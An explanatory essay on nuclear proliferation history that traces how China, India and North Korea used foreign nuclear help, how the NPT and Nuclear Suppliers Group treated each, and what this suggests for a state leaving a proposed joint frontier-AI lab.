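# How China, India and North Korea were treated after turning nuclear assistance into weapons, and what this means for leaving a joint AI lab

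## The nuclear help the three countries received and the promises they broke

China, India and North Korea all used foreign nuclear assistance before they built nuclear weapons, and other governments have since treated them very differently. China is legally recognized as a nuclear-weapon state. India can buy reactors and fuel abroad under an exemption that the exporting countries made for it alone, while North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006. The three cases raise the question of whether penalties still deter other states if governments eventually accept a state that turned shared technology into weapons.

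After India's 1974 nuclear test, an American official wrote that potential nuclear powers were "unquestionably scrutinizing" the reactions of the United States and others, according to a record held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The United States therefore had to consider how any response would affect those countries as well as India.

The same question would arise for a joint AI lab, a proposed project in which several governments would develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) together and share the results. A member could leave the lab with what it had gained there.

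### The treaty and the suppliers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and every other country joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, the treaty has about 190 members, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

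Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and nuclear-weapon states promise not to help them do so. In return, every member keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty's text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

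The treaty thus spreads nuclear technology on purpose and relies on promises about its use. This arrangement is delicate because civilian and military programmes need much of the same equipment. A bomb requires either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for weapons. A reactor produces plutonium in its fuel as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract the plutonium.

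The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks those promises through safeguards. It tracks nuclear material and sends inspectors to confirm that the material stays in peaceful use. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT must accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. An older type of agreement covers only the facilities or materials it lists, so a country can run an inspected reactor near an uninspected one. Ahlström, in *Legal aspects of the Indian–US Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, counted five of these older agreements for India and no full-scope ones. Neither type can physically prevent a country from diverting material. Ahlström explains that full-scope safeguards are supposed to detect a diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Their success therefore depends heavily on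 what governments do after inspectors report.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets guidelines for nuclear exports. It grew out of India's 1974 test, after which seven major suppliers met in London to tighten their rules, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a research centre in Vienna. The group now has 48 participating governments and decides by consensus. Its guidelines, first published in 1978, are voluntary. Their main condition today is that a non-nuclear-weapon state can receive nuclear material and reactors only if it has full-scope safeguards, and VCDNP lists further conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology. A country that keeps a weapons programme outside the NPT cannot meet the safeguards condition, so India needed a waiver from the group in 2008.

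The main dates in the three cases are as follows.

| Country | Foreign help | First test | Main later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet civilian aid from 1955; weapons aid from 1957; last Soviet experts left in August 1960 | 16 October 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, which it joined in 1992 |
| India | Canadian reactor and US heavy water, both under agreements of 1956 | 18 May 1974 | NSG waiver in 2008 |
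| North Korea | Soviet-bloc training from 1956; Soviet research reactor in the 1960s | 9 October 2006 | UN sanctions since 2006 |

### China and the Soviet Union

Soviet nuclear aid to China began as civilian aid. When Mao Zedong raised the subject of nuclear weapons in October 1954, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was taken aback and offered a small research reactor instead. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) attributes this offer, and the much larger ones that followed, to Khrushchev's need for Mao's support in the power struggles after Stalin's death. The Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme in January 1955. Three months later, the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. From 1956 Chinese physicists also worked at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, outside Moscow.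 Eleven socialist countries founded the institute, and its rules gave every member a share in the research results.

In October 1957 Moscow agreed to help China with the weapons themselves. It promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and a supply of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that such equipment processes. Soviet specialists went to China to lecture on the design of a 1951 Soviet bomb, although their superiors rejected a proposal to share a more advanced one.

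In summer 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island that the government on Taiwan held, without consulting its Soviet ally, and Khrushchev came to regret the agreement. The Soviet side began to stall, first asking China to build a special storeroom for the model bomb and then complaining that the storeroom was not secure enough. The formal refusal came in June 1959. The Soviet Central Committee's *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) put off a decision on the bomb and its design data for about two years, on the grounds that news of such a transfer could wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva. The letter still offered help with a nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material. By late August 1960 that help had ended too, and every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home. Shen and Xia report that only nine of the 30 industrial projects in the agreements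 were complete by then.

What the Soviets left behind still mattered a great deal, especially the half-built enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through a long series of porous barriers to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. According to Zhang's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017), Moscow had agreed in 1956 to supply retired Soviet equipment for the plant. When relations soured, the Chinese ministry in charge sped up construction so that its engineers could learn as much as possible before the Soviet experts left. The first diffusers were installed in the last days of 1959. Chinese engineers completed the assembly by November 1962, and a pilot facility with two simple stoves produced the plant's first feed gas. Lanzhou began producing weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, nine months before China's first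 nuclear test.

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. The history of Lanzhou supports this, as does the scale of the training. While one Soviet team worked at China's main nuclear physics institute, the institute's staff grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 people. But their conclusion is only about timing, and China might still have built a bomb later without the agreements. Mao had told colleagues in 1955 that they could succeed on their own if they had to. The Soviet withdrawal delayed China and may have strengthened its resolve. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to deliver the model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

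### India, Canada and the United States

Western governments helped India on the condition that it use their help peacefully. On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asian countries. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, the reactor was for peaceful purposes only. India supplied the site, labour and local materials, while Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture and trained the staff. The United States provided the heavy water, which slows neutrons and so allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India promised to use the heavy water to research and apply atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The reactor, named CIRUS, started up in 1960.

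Canada had few ways to check the promise. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a memorandum of a conversation in Washington, describes a confidential letter that a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed to an American official. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records and carry out the inspections. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel, which, according to the letter itself, nobody could distinguish from plutonium that Indian fuel had produced in the same reactor. The American replied that he thought the Canadians had no safeguards at all.

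Canada had given up most of its bargaining power before it began negotiating controls. Williamson explains that the 1956 agreement did not provide for safeguards, and by the time the issue had to be settled, Canada was too deeply committed to insist on them. Canadian officials expected that if Canada refused to sign, India would finish the reactor alone with Indian fuel, and they feared that a failure would damage Canada's reputation.

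On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from spent fuel from the CIRUS reactor, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India had received a narrower kind of help than China, since nobody had taught its scientists how to design a bomb. But fissile material is usually the hardest part of a weapon to obtain, and India's came from a reactor that Canada had built and the United States had initially supplied with heavy water.

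### North Korea and the Soviet Union

North Korea was a founding member of the Dubna institute, and its scientists trained there and elsewhere in the Soviet Union. In the 1960s the Soviets also supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. But the plutonium for North Korea's first weapons came from a different reactor on the same site, which North Korea built itself and started in 1986. That reactor ran on natural uranium and graphite, so it needed no imported enriched fuel or heavy water.

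Soviet help gave North Korea trained people and some experience of running a reactor. This was useful, but it contributed much less directly to a bomb than the Lanzhou plant did in China or the CIRUS fuel rods did in India. North Korea is the weakest of the three examples of a state turning foreign assistance into a bomb, so its later punishment is poor evidence of how governments respond to that alone. It is much better evidence of how they respond when a state violates a treaty and withdraws from it.

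### What each country had promised

China broke no treaty when it tested, because the NPT did not yet exist, and the Soviet Union had knowingly begun helping it towards a bomb in 1957. There was little deception even in the earlier years of civilian assistance. Shen and Xia cite the memoirs of Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser, who recalled that the Chinese repeatedly said their main purpose was to learn how to extract bomb material, and that the Soviets declined to respond. Moscow later complained about China's conduct as an ally, not about any misuse of the equipment.

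India's case depends on what "peaceful use" meant. India never joined the NPT, so its obligations lay in the peaceful-use assurances of 1956, which did not specify whether an explosion could be peaceful. The idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion was less strange then than it sounds now, and the NPT itself promises non-nuclear-weapon states a share in the benefits of such explosions, although it forbids them to make the devices. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable sent by a US diplomat on the day of the test, records that Washington had told India in 1970 that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also gave a similar warning about Canadian plutonium before the test. India insisted on its freedom to use the technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosives, as the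 National Security Archive notes.

Schneider thought the United States now had a problem with the Indian government, but he also reviewed India's public statements and found "no dissimulation" in them. That seems fair. India stretched the 1956 wording and went against the meaning that both suppliers had since spelled out to it. But India had never accepted that meaning, so it is debatable whether it broke its word or exploited a badly drafted promise.

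North Korea has no comparable defence. It joined the NPT in December 1985, which obliged it to accept full-scope safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the IAEA found it in noncompliance in April 1993 and referred it to the UN Security Council. North Korea had announced in March that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended that decision in June and did not declare its withdrawal until January 2003. Lawyers still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, but North Korea committed the violation while it was undoubtedly a member.

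The countries that received more help therefore committed less serious breaches. China received the most assistance and violated no treaty, while North Korea relied least on its supplier and committed the clearest violation. Any comparison of how the three were treated afterwards has to separate the amount of help from the seriousness of the breach, because a harsher penalty may reflect the broken treaty and have little to do with the borrowed technology.

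## China's recognition as a nuclear-weapon state

China had broken no treaty when it tested its first bomb in October 1964. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, and its definition of a nuclear-weapon state covered five countries, including China. China had taken no part in the negotiations and did not join the treaty until 1992.

### The definition and its cut-off date

China's legal status comes from one sentence in Article IX(3) of the treaty, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. The only test is whether a state had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The state did not have to join the treaty, justify its weapons or obtain anyone's consent. The sentence begins "For the purposes of this Treaty", so it determines only which of the treaty's duties apply to a state.

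Recognition as a nuclear-weapon state is separate from diplomatic recognition, by which one government accepts another as the lawful government of a country. In 1968 the United States still treated the authorities on Taiwan as the government of China, and they held China's seat at the United Nations. They signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in January 1970. But only the government in Beijing had exploded a bomb, so American negotiators had agreed to a definition of a nuclear-weapon state that covered a government the United States did not recognize.

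Recognition did not mean approval of China's weapons either, since the treaty also commits its members to work towards nuclear disarmament. But Shaker (1980), an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, points out in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the definition turned a factual difference between states into a legal one. The drafters settled on two groups of countries, although Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden, had distinguished four, from the superpowers down to states with no prospect of a bomb, and doubted that one treaty could fit them all.

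Negotiators took longer to settle the date. The first American draft, of August 1965, defined a nuclear state as one with independent power to use nuclear weapons as of a certain date, but left the date blank. The Soviet draft of the following month referred simply to states "possessing" nuclear weapons. In 1966 the British representative objected that, without a base date, a state could delay ratifying the treaty until it had built its own weapons.

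The United States and the Soviet Union filled in the blank with 1 January 1967 in their joint draft of 24 August 1967. The wording never changed after that, according to Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, a history by a former Soviet diplomat. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) gives the official reason for the date. Late in 1966 the UN General Assembly had appealed to all states to refrain from anything conducive to the spread of nuclear weapons while the treaty was being negotiated, and a state that tested after 1 January 1967 would have defied that appeal.

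This explains only why the date was not later. A cut-off before October 1964 would have made China a non-nuclear-weapon state, which could have joined only by giving up its bombs. The drafters probably saw no point in a rule that China would certainly reject. China had been a large part of the reason for wanting a treaty. In December 1963 the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Canada's foreign minister that China accounted for 95 percent of the American interest in an agreement, according to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014). VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2019) explains that after the Chinese test the Soviet Union also worried that several nuclear-armed states could soon lie on its borders. By 1967 it was too late to stop China from getting the bomb, but a treaty could still stop West Germany, Japan, Sweden or India.

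### What the bomb cost China

China was isolated for many years, but mostly for reasons unrelated to its bomb. The United States had withheld diplomatic recognition since the communist victory of 1949 and had banned trade with China since the Korean War. Some of the isolation was Mao's own policy. The nuclear programme itself led to the loss of Soviet help, the risk of an American attack and some additional trade controls.

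For a time, China faced a real risk of attack. William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, recalled President Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy the Chinese facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that Kennedy's officials began contingency planning for air attacks and, after talks with a Taiwanese general in 1963, also considered a commando raid from Taiwan. The officials hoped for Soviet cooperation too, but Khrushchev rebuffed them.

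Robert Johnson, a State Department official, did much to weaken the case for a strike. In an April 1964 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. American intelligence was so poor that an attack might miss important plants, and China would then keep building. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that on 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone. They left open joint action with Moscow and sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later, but the Soviets remained unresponsive. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

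Other governments did little to punish China afterwards. A colleague noted that Rusk was disappointed at the "lack of opprobrium", and American officials observed that some people in Asia were proud of an Asian achievement. In January 1965 a presidential committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, declined to recommend an attack. It called for a treaty against the further spread of nuclear weapons, a review of policy towards China, and efforts to bring China into arms control. Burr and Richelson conclude that the president had tacitly decided to tolerate the Chinese bomb but looked for ways to slow the programme through trade controls.

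China's nuclear test added little to the penalties the country already faced. The main measures predated the test, and the United States had abandoned its most serious new threat before it. The effect of the trade controls is hard to quantify because the wider embargo would have blocked many of the same goods anyway.

### How China came back in

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat, including its permanent place on the Security Council, to the government in Beijing. The United States lifted its trade embargo in the same year. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had predicted in 1961 that a nuclear-armed China would attract "stronger pressure" for its full acceptance. All five permanent members now had nuclear weapons, but this does not show that the bomb earned China its place, because China had held a permanent seat since 1945, before it had any nuclear programme, and the dispute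 was about which government should occupy it.

The rivalry between China and the Soviet Union better explains the change in American policy. In an October 1963 paper, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department analyst, argued that the United States should help the weaker side to keep the two apart. He thought a modest Chinese nuclear force might serve American interests if it could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States. Burr sees the paper as the basis of the diplomacy that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger pursued in the early 1970s, when Sonnenfeldt worked for Kissinger. The bomb may have made China more useful as a counterweight, but the United States was chiefly interested in the split.

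China was slower to join the nuclear institutions. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and voluntarily put civilian facilities under safeguards. For most of this period it condemned the NPT as a tool for protecting the great powers' monopoly. France took a similar view, although the treaty counted both countries as nuclear-weapon states. An account published by the IAEA describes the French objection that the treaty would merely bring about the "non-armament of unarmed countries". Neither government needed to sign the treaty to keep its weapons, so objecting did not put them at risk.

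China's legislature approved accession on 29 December 1991, and the government completed it on 9 March 1992. There are at least three explanations for the timing.

The first concerns China's reputation. *China and Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Nanthasakulkarn, 2010), a Chulalongkorn University thesis, argues that China wanted to repair its image as a responsible major power. Its nuclear cooperation with Iran, Pakistan and Algeria had drawn criticism, and talk of a "China threat" was growing abroad. Its suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989 had also damaged its standing.

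A second explanation is the longer-term change in Chinese politics. After Mao's death in 1976, the leadership opened the economy and came to see advantages in institutions it had once denounced. This explains well why China joined the IAEA in 1984, but not why it waited eight more years to join the NPT.

Finally, China was increasingly isolated outside the treaty. According to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019), the NPT had 141 parties at the end of 1990, and South Africa joined in 1991. France had announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognized nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. China acceded about five months before France did.

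These explanations are compatible. Reform made membership acceptable to China's leaders, while criticism of China's exports and the French decision made it harder for them to keep waiting. None of these explanations depends on a deal in which other governments forgave the 1964 test.

### Whether 1992 was a pardon

By 1992, the treaty's text had defined China as a nuclear-weapon state for 24 years. China's recognition was not a pardon, because its 1964 test was not an offence under the treaty and no penalty for the test remained by 1992.

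When China joined the treaty, it promised, as a nuclear-weapon state, not to spread nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. It could also no longer export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. It kept its arsenal and remained exempt from full-scope safeguards. It also gained a veto over amendments, which need the vote of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty.

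China's recent exports were the only thing the other members could be said to have overlooked when they admitted it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Its dealings with Iran, Pakistan and Algeria had worried many of them, but they set no special conditions. This was still a reasonable exchange, because membership placed such exports under binding rules for the first time.

The case for calling China's treatment a reward is much stronger for 1968 than for 1992. The drafters gave a permanent legal privilege to every state that had tested a nuclear weapon before the treaty's cutoff date, though they could have described all nuclear weapons as equally unlawful or required every possessor to disarm by a deadline. China qualified, having first tested a bomb less than four years before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty therefore accommodated China before China had promised anything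 in return.

### China's record since it joined

China has since joined most of the arrangements that it once stayed out of. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025) lists the main steps:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
| 1997 | Joined the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that lists the goods requiring safeguards |
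| 2002 | Completed the procedures for an Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access, before any other nuclear-weapon state |
| 2004 | Joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| 2020 | Adopted a general export control law |

These steps are a matter of public record, but the ministry's broader claim that China does not help any country develop weapons of mass destruction deserves more caution. This is a government's description of its own conduct, and other suppliers have disputed China's later reactor sales to Pakistan. China's handling of individual exports would also be better evidence of compliance than joining a group and passing a law.

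The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a project that tracks support for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, reports in its profile *China* that the country has never ratified the test-ban treaty and that its safeguards agreement with the IAEA is a voluntary offer. By its count, China had 500 warheads at the beginning of 2024, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The number has probably risen since, because China was then expanding its forces rapidly. The Monitor urges China to comply with its duty to negotiate on disarmament.

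Recognition has not limited China's nuclear expansion, because the NPT sets no ceiling on the arsenals of nuclear-weapon states. Membership has brought clearer rules on what China may sell to other countries, but it restrains China's own weapons program much less.

### Why later states cannot follow China

A state that first tested after 1966 can never meet the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, however well it behaves. Shaker concluded that such a state would have to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty has no third category, and would immediately be bound not to make nuclear weapons. It would have to stop its weapons programme or persuade the members to amend the treaty. South Africa, which had built a few devices but exploded none, gave them up and then joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

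The fixed date therefore makes China a poor precedent for a state considering a bomb today, but a more worrying one for a state that expects a new treaty and has not yet acted. Rushing a test is worthwhile for that state if the benefit of joining the privileged class, multiplied by the probability of testing before the eventual cut-off, exceeds the drawbacks of rushing. If negotiators announce a date some years ahead, a capable state can be nearly certain of meeting it, so the announcement itself encourages a race.

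The drafters of the NPT avoided the worst of this problem by choosing a date that had already passed when they published it in August 1967, so nobody could hurry to meet it. But the American draft of 1965 had left a blank for the date, which gave governments more than a year's notice that there would be one. No new state tested in that period. This is only weak evidence that the incentive was harmless, because a bomb takes years to build and many of the states with the necessary skills were American allies or neutrals. Backdating may also work less well a second time, since governments that know about 1967 could expect it and start earlier.

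Changing the cutoff date to admit a latecomer would be extremely difficult. One third of the parties can call a conference to consider an amendment, but approval requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* notes that India would need such an amendment to become a recognized nuclear-weapon state. China, which met the cutoff by a little over two years, could block it.

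## India's exemption from the rules on nuclear trade

India regained access to nuclear trade without any amendment to the NPT. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India alone a waiver from the rule that would otherwise have barred this trade. India kept its weapons and the plants that make them, but it still counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and American law.

India's waiver is also less secure than China's recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. Other governments cannot remove China's status without changing the treaty that grants it, whereas India's exemption is a policy of a voluntary group, and any supplier can stop selling to India when it chooses.

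### The penalties after 1974 and 1998

Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 test and ended it in 1976. In 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of major nuclear exports and required the government to end nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that tested a nuclear device from then on.

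The new law caused an immediate problem at Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai that American companies had built and that ran on American uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for the US Congress, describes what followed. The American nuclear regulator refused to license more fuel, and President Carter sent two further shipments by executive order. The House of Representatives voted to stop the shipments, but the vote in the Senate narrowly failed. American exports ended after 1980. France then supplied the fuel until it adopted the full-scope condition itself in 1995. China, which had not yet joined the suppliers' group, also sold India fuel for Tarapur, and Russia supplied some from 2001 to 2004.

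India therefore lost its original supplier but kept finding others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group hurt India more when it adopted the full-scope safeguards rule, which it did only in 1992, 18 years after the test. The rule closed most of the world market to India, but it did not apply to earlier agreements, so Russia could build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India.

In May 1998 India exploded several more devices and this time called them weapons. Pakistan tested its own within weeks. The UN Security Council called on both countries to stop their weapons programmes but imposed no sanctions. American law left President Clinton less choice, and the United States ended most economic aid to India, stopped arms sales and government credit, and opposed World Bank loans for anything beyond basic human needs.

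Congress soon gave the president power to waive these sanctions, and Clinton relaxed some before the end of 1998. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining economic sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on the United States. India had not signed the test-ban treaty or given up any weapons in return. But the 1978 law and the suppliers' 1992 rule still blocked nuclear trade with India.

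### From the joint statement to the safeguards agreement

On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, issued a joint statement. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with other governments to adjust the international rules, so that India could have "full civil nuclear energy cooperation and trade". Singh promised that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, told senators that India had made nuclear trade the central issue in the partnership.

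To keep his side of the bargain, Bush needed the consent of Congress and of all 45 governments that then belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India also needed a new agreement with the IAEA. The process took more than three years.

**The separation plan.** In March 2006 the two governments agreed which Indian facilities would count as civilian. Six of India's 22 power reactors were already under safeguards, and India would raise that number to 14 by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did the fast breeder reactors (which can produce more plutonium than they consume), the enrichment plants, nearly all the reprocessing plants, and the research reactors CIRUS and Dhruva. India shut down CIRUS, the source of the plutonium for the 1974 test, at the end of 2010.

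India alone would decide whether any future reactor was civilian. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the plan would really separate civilian facilities from military ones, because India left some facilities off the civilian list only for being near strategic ones, and the reactors on the military side would still supply the public electricity grid.

In December 2006 Bush signed the Henry J. Hyde Act, which allowed the president to exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope safeguards condition and from the cut-off that India's 1998 tests had triggered. He first had to certify that India had met several requirements, including a credible separation plan, and that the suppliers' group had agreed to an exemption by consensus. The act gave no exemption for a future test. It also barred almost all American exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India.

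India and the United States settled the text of their cooperation agreement in July 2007. It does not mention nuclear tests. Either side may end the agreement on one year's notice, and may stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. The United States may then demand the return of what it has supplied. Before acting, however, the two governments must consider whether a "changed security environment" led to the dispute. This would give India an argument if it carried out a nuclear test after China or Pakistan did.

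In the agreement, the United States also promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that would cover the lifetime of the reactors and, if supplies were interrupted, to bring together other friendly suppliers. A spokesperson for India's governing Congress Party said that such a reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped trading with India after a nuclear test. The State Department had told a committee of Congress the opposite in January 2008 and asked it not to publish the answer. The committee's chairman, Howard Berman, released it on 2 September, two days before the suppliers' decisive meeting.

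**The safeguards agreement.** Singh's government depended on communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal, so India did not open talks with the IAEA until November 2007. When Singh took the finished text to the agency's board in July 2008, four of those parties withdrew their support, and the government narrowly survived a confidence vote. The board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

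The preamble to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows India to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail. India did not define the phrase, and critics worried that India might remove reactors from inspection if other countries cut off fuel after an Indian nuclear test. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination override the preamble.

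### What the waiver permits and what it omits

The suppliers adopted the waiver in Vienna on 6 September 2008. Its text, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), is less than two pages long. It takes note of steps that India had "voluntarily taken" and bases the exemption on them. India had already been doing some of these things before 2005:

| India's commitment | How much of it was new |
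|---|---|
| Separate its civilian facilities and declare them to the IAEA | New, although India chose the facilities |
| Conclude a safeguards agreement for civilian facilities | New, and extended inspection to eight more power reactors |
| Sign an Additional Protocol | New, but India's version covers only information about its nuclear exports |
| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it | Existing policy |
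| Control its nuclear exports effectively | The UN Security Council had required this of every state since 2004 |
| Follow the suppliers' guidelines | New, and India had hesitated because it has no vote on changes to them |
| Continue its test moratorium and support talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons | Existing policy since 1998 |

In return, suppliers may sell India anything on the group's "trigger list", which covers nuclear material, reactors and other items made specially for nuclear use. They may also sell dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Everything must go to civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. The waiver kept the group's general rule at the time on enrichment and reprocessing technology, which asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" but did not forbid sales.

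The waiver has no provision for ending trade if India tests another nuclear weapon. A test would break one of the commitments the exemption is based on, and any member can call a meeting if it believes that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations". The group's guidelines list a nuclear explosion as a reason to consider cutting off supplies. But the group decides by consensus, so one government that wanted to keep selling could block a joint cut-off.

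If India tested again, each supplier would have to decide for itself whether to keep trading. American law would end American nuclear trade with India unless the president intervened, and the Republican senator Richard Lugar told the Senate that the agreement would be "over" if India tested. But according to the Congressional Research Service, an agreement that Russia and India initialled in December 2009 provides for Russia to keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ends. India could therefore probably expect some fuel after another test, as it did at Tarapur after 1980.

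### How the last opponents gave way

The group first discussed the American proposal on 21 and 22 August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected that it would undermine the NPT. According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, almost half of the members proposed changes, about 50 in total. The six governments wanted trade to end automatically if India conducted a nuclear test, and an explicit ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption without either condition.

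Some governments softened their positions before the next meeting. According to IDSA, a research institute in New Delhi, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, for example, said that Indian nuclear power would help to control global warming. The group met again on 4 September for a session planned to last two days, and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned foreign officials throughout.

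On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated India's commitment to a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on testing. Several governments later said his statement had persuaded them, though it contained nothing new. The day before, a spokesperson for his party had said India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required it. Mukherjee may simply have given reluctant governments a respectable reason to agree to something they no longer expected to stop.

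The second day ended at 2.30 in the morning with automatic termination still unresolved. A commentary from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, names only Austria and Ireland as holding out at that point, while the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* also lists New Zealand among the last to give in. Lewis (2008), an American arms control specialist, wrote that China had apparently tried to block the waiver behind the scenes and that Bush had to approach President Hu Jintao directly.

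A diplomat told the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) that the remaining opponents received two assurances: no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and members would consider India's record on its commitments before approving any sale. The governments put these assurances in national statements, which became part of the group's internal records, but not in the waiver itself. American diplomats could also point out that the group was already negotiating a general rule that would probably exclude India from enrichment and reprocessing technology.

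The national statements went much further on testing than the waiver did. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested. Japan called an end to trade "the logical consequence" of a test, according to Kimball (2008), the director of the Arms Control Association and a strong critic of the decision. Germany said it expected India to take further steps, including ending its production of fissile material for weapons.

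Kimball argued that these statements, together with American law, made it very likely that suppliers would stop trading after a test. That may be too optimistic, because a national statement commits only the government that makes it, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had no reactors to sell. Their main power was their veto over the waiver, which they gave up when they joined the consensus. France and Russia had much more to sell and had already negotiated preliminary agreements with India. As members, each could also block a joint cut-off.

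One diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence". Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It entered into force on 6 December 2008. The Senate rejected an amendment that would have stated plainly that American policy was to end nuclear trade if India conducted a nuclear test. Opponents of the amendment said existing law made it unnecessary.

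### What India gave and what it gained

India's most substantial concession was to open eight more power reactors to inspection, so they can no longer serve as an uninspected source of plutonium for weapons. But India had its own reasons to accept this, since it was short of uranium and could use imported fuel only in reactors under safeguards. Anil Kakodkar, then chair of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said in July 2008 that India would declare a facility civilian only if the facility benefited from full nuclear cooperation.

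India's promise to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines also had some value to other governments, because India could have supplied countries that the group refused to serve. But India had not done so before 2005, so the promise mainly made it more certain that this restraint would continue. India did not agree to stop making fissile material for weapons, limit its arsenal or sign the test-ban treaty.

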